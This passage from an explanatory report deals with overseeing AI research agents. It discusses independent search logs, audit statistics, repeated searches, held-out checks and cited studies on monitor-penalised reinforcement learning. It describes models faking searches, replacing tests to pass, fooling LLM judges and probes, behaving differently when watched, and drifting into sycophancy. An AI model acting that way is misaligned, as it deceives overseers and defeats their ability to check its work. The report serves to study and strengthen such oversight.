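which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward uses no monitor, so the model isn't trained against one. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. For a research agent, though, reasoning can predict the answer perfectly without revealing what the answer is based on. "The drug works, so I will answer yes" is highly informative about the output, but an overseer learns nothing from it about the registry.

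### Records that the agent doesn't write

The simplest protection is to have the search tool write the log. The tool records each query, the time, the results and a copy of every page it delivered, and stores them where the agent can't edit them. The agent can then no longer gain by describing searches it never made. This mostly requires storage and engineering work. A typical run in Liu and Zhu's tests produces well under a megabyte of text. Images and full copies of long pages take more space, and some pages contain private information that the overseer has to protect.

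Such a log shows what the agent received, but not how the agent used it. An agent that opens the registry entry and ignores it leaves the same tool log as one that reads it carefully. Comparing the log with the report therefore still matters, as do tests that alter the evidence.

An overseer with an independent log can recompute the signals from the raw results instead of accepting the agent's account. If the drug agent reports that it consulted twenty sources, a program can group pages with nearly identical text and find that nineteen repeat one press release. If the agent lists ten new facts, a second model can check whether they appear in the pages and are relevant to the question.

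Simple counts require almost no computing, but a careful analysis such as Sang and colleagues' evidence graph costs nearly two dollars a run. A recomputed signal also depends on how it is defined; word overlap misses a reworded copy, much as the F1 score missed repeated critiques. Recomputing a signal stops an agent from misreporting it, but the agent can still raise the signal itself with little effort, for example by opening one page on each of twenty unrelated sites.

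### Repeating searches and auditing runs

An overseer can have a different model repeat part of the search. Running the same query again tests only whether the log is accurate. Writing new queries for the same claim is more useful because it can turn up contrary evidence that the agent missed or left out. To save effort, the overseer can concentrate on the searches that the conclusion depends on, which may be only three out of thirty.

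Pages and rankings change from day to day, so a mismatch doesn't prove faking. Matching results can still be unreliable, because two models may miss the same things, particularly if one was trained on the other's output. A search engine that ranks a press release first for one model will also probably do so for the other.

Random audits, in which people examine a sample of runs in full, are better at estimating how common faking is than at catching each case. Suppose an auditor examines $n$ randomly chosen runs, detects a faked search with probability $d$, and finds none. The highest rate of faking $f$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

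$$(1 - d f)^n = 0.05.$$

With 100 audits and a detection rate of 80%, $f$ is about 3.7%. At half an hour each, the audits take 50 hours of skilled work. They would support a statement about the agent's runs in general, but a doctor reading one answer would learn only that it came from a system in which faking is fairly rare. The detection rate is also hard to know, because planted fakes measure it only for similar fakes, just as planted errors measure detection only for similar errors.

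The agent shouldn't be able to tell which runs people will examine. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Choosing the sample after the runs have finished avoids this problem, as long as all runs take place under the same conditions. OpenAI uses audits on a larger scale. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of internal traffic, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the ways it evaluates its monitors.

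### Using a monitor in training

A developer who has a good monitor for detecting faking will be tempted to use it to penalise faking during training. The monitor then becomes part of the reward, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Wong, Engels and Nanda studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks with known loopholes. The model could cheat on programming problems by replacing the tests, on medical questions by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and on biographies by inventing facts.

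On the programming task, the model received a penalty whenever a monitor flagged its work. One monitor was an LLM judge and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal calculations. With either penalty, most training runs still ended in cheating. The model had learned to produce work that the monitors misjudged.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues showed this with artificial monitors that had access to the correct verdict but gave the wrong one at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. Those that were right 70% and 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy, probably because random errors have no pattern to exploit, whereas a real monitor tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of work.

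The rewards also show when honest work pays. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the figures in the paper imply a penalty of 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns an average of

$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8.$$

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns

$$0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25,$$

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. Honest work is therefore more profitable. But if honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, they also earn 0.8, and the advantage disappears. This fits another of the study's results. Without any monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set. A developer training a research agent might similarly begin with questions that careful searching can usually answer.

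Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating. Heavier ones suppressed it more often, but when the penalty was based on a probe, they also strengthened the training incentive for the model to change its internal calculations so that the probe stopped working. Under the heaviest penalties, 40% of runs ended up producing only incorrect programs.

Wong and colleagues reduced cheating on the medical task by 23 percentage points by using a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. This brought cheating down to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance didn't suffer. On the biography task, an improved judge reduced cheating by 86 points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9. They still conclude that no method fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance. The study used one small model and loopholes that the researchers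 understood in advance, whereas someone training a search agent would seldom have labels showing which searches were faked.

Another approach is to train the monitor against an opponent. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a reward and another, the auditor, to recognise the exploits. They then scaled down the usual training reward when the auditor suspected a response. Before reward training, Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests in 3.8% of its programs. Ordinary training raised this to 56.9%, while training with the auditor raised it only to 18.4%, which is still almost five times the starting rate. The method also requires training two extra models. Because the auditor stays fixed during the final stage, it could become unreliable as the model changes, like Cheng and colleagues' predictor,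 so a developer would have to keep testing it.

### Keeping some signals out of training

The alternative is to leave some signals out of the reward and use them only to check the finished agent. TikTok's query rewriter is an example. Each week the researchers train a new version, and software releases it only if three reward-like measures improve and four other measures, including query length, stay within set limits. The software rejected four of 20 versions. Three of those failed only on the stability measures, and *CoRe* reports that a test based on reward alone would have released them.

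If a signal is kept out of training, the agent can't learn from it, and developers will be more tempted to train on it once it exposes a problem. When the TikTok researchers added a length penalty to the reward, query length became partly a training target, which made it a less independent check for the next form of padding. A developer who trains on signals this way needs a supply of new ones. Rejecting versions of an agent because of a held-out signal also selects weakly for agents that do well on it, though 20 decisions in five months put much less pressure on the signal than many thousands of scored attempts.

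A held-out signal can also become less reliable even if it is never used in training. In three training runs, Wong and colleagues found that the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. These judges were different models from different companies, but they had the same instructions and apparently many of the same weaknesses. Faking can also spread between tasks. A model that Beigi and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tests became 22.5% more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, although it was not rewarded for doing so.

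A held-out check should therefore work differently from the one used in training. If the training reward comes from a language model's rating of the search, a second language model is a poor check. Measuring whether the answer changes when the evidence changes, or having a person read the registry, is less likely to fail for the same reason as the reward.

### When the pages themselves mislead

An agent can pass all of these checks and still report something false, because the people who write web pages may be trying to mislead it. Suppose the drug's manufacturer publishes its flattering result on several websites that look independent. The tool's log will accurately record that the agent read them. A recomputed count may include them as separate sources if their wording differs enough, and a second model that repeats the search may find the same pages. The agent will score well on dependence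 on evidence, since its answer does come from what it read. A misleading page can also influence an LLM judge that reads it while checking the agent's work.

The best defence is the fact-checkers' habit of finding out who is behind a page and looking for a record that its author doesn't control. Developers can test for this habit by planting misleading pages in a fixed collection, as Chen and colleagues did for TRACE, and recording whether the agent checks other sources before accepting their claims. Such a test takes work to build and covers only the kinds of deception its designers think of. Even the trial registry is an imperfect check, because the company running a trial usually supplies the entry.
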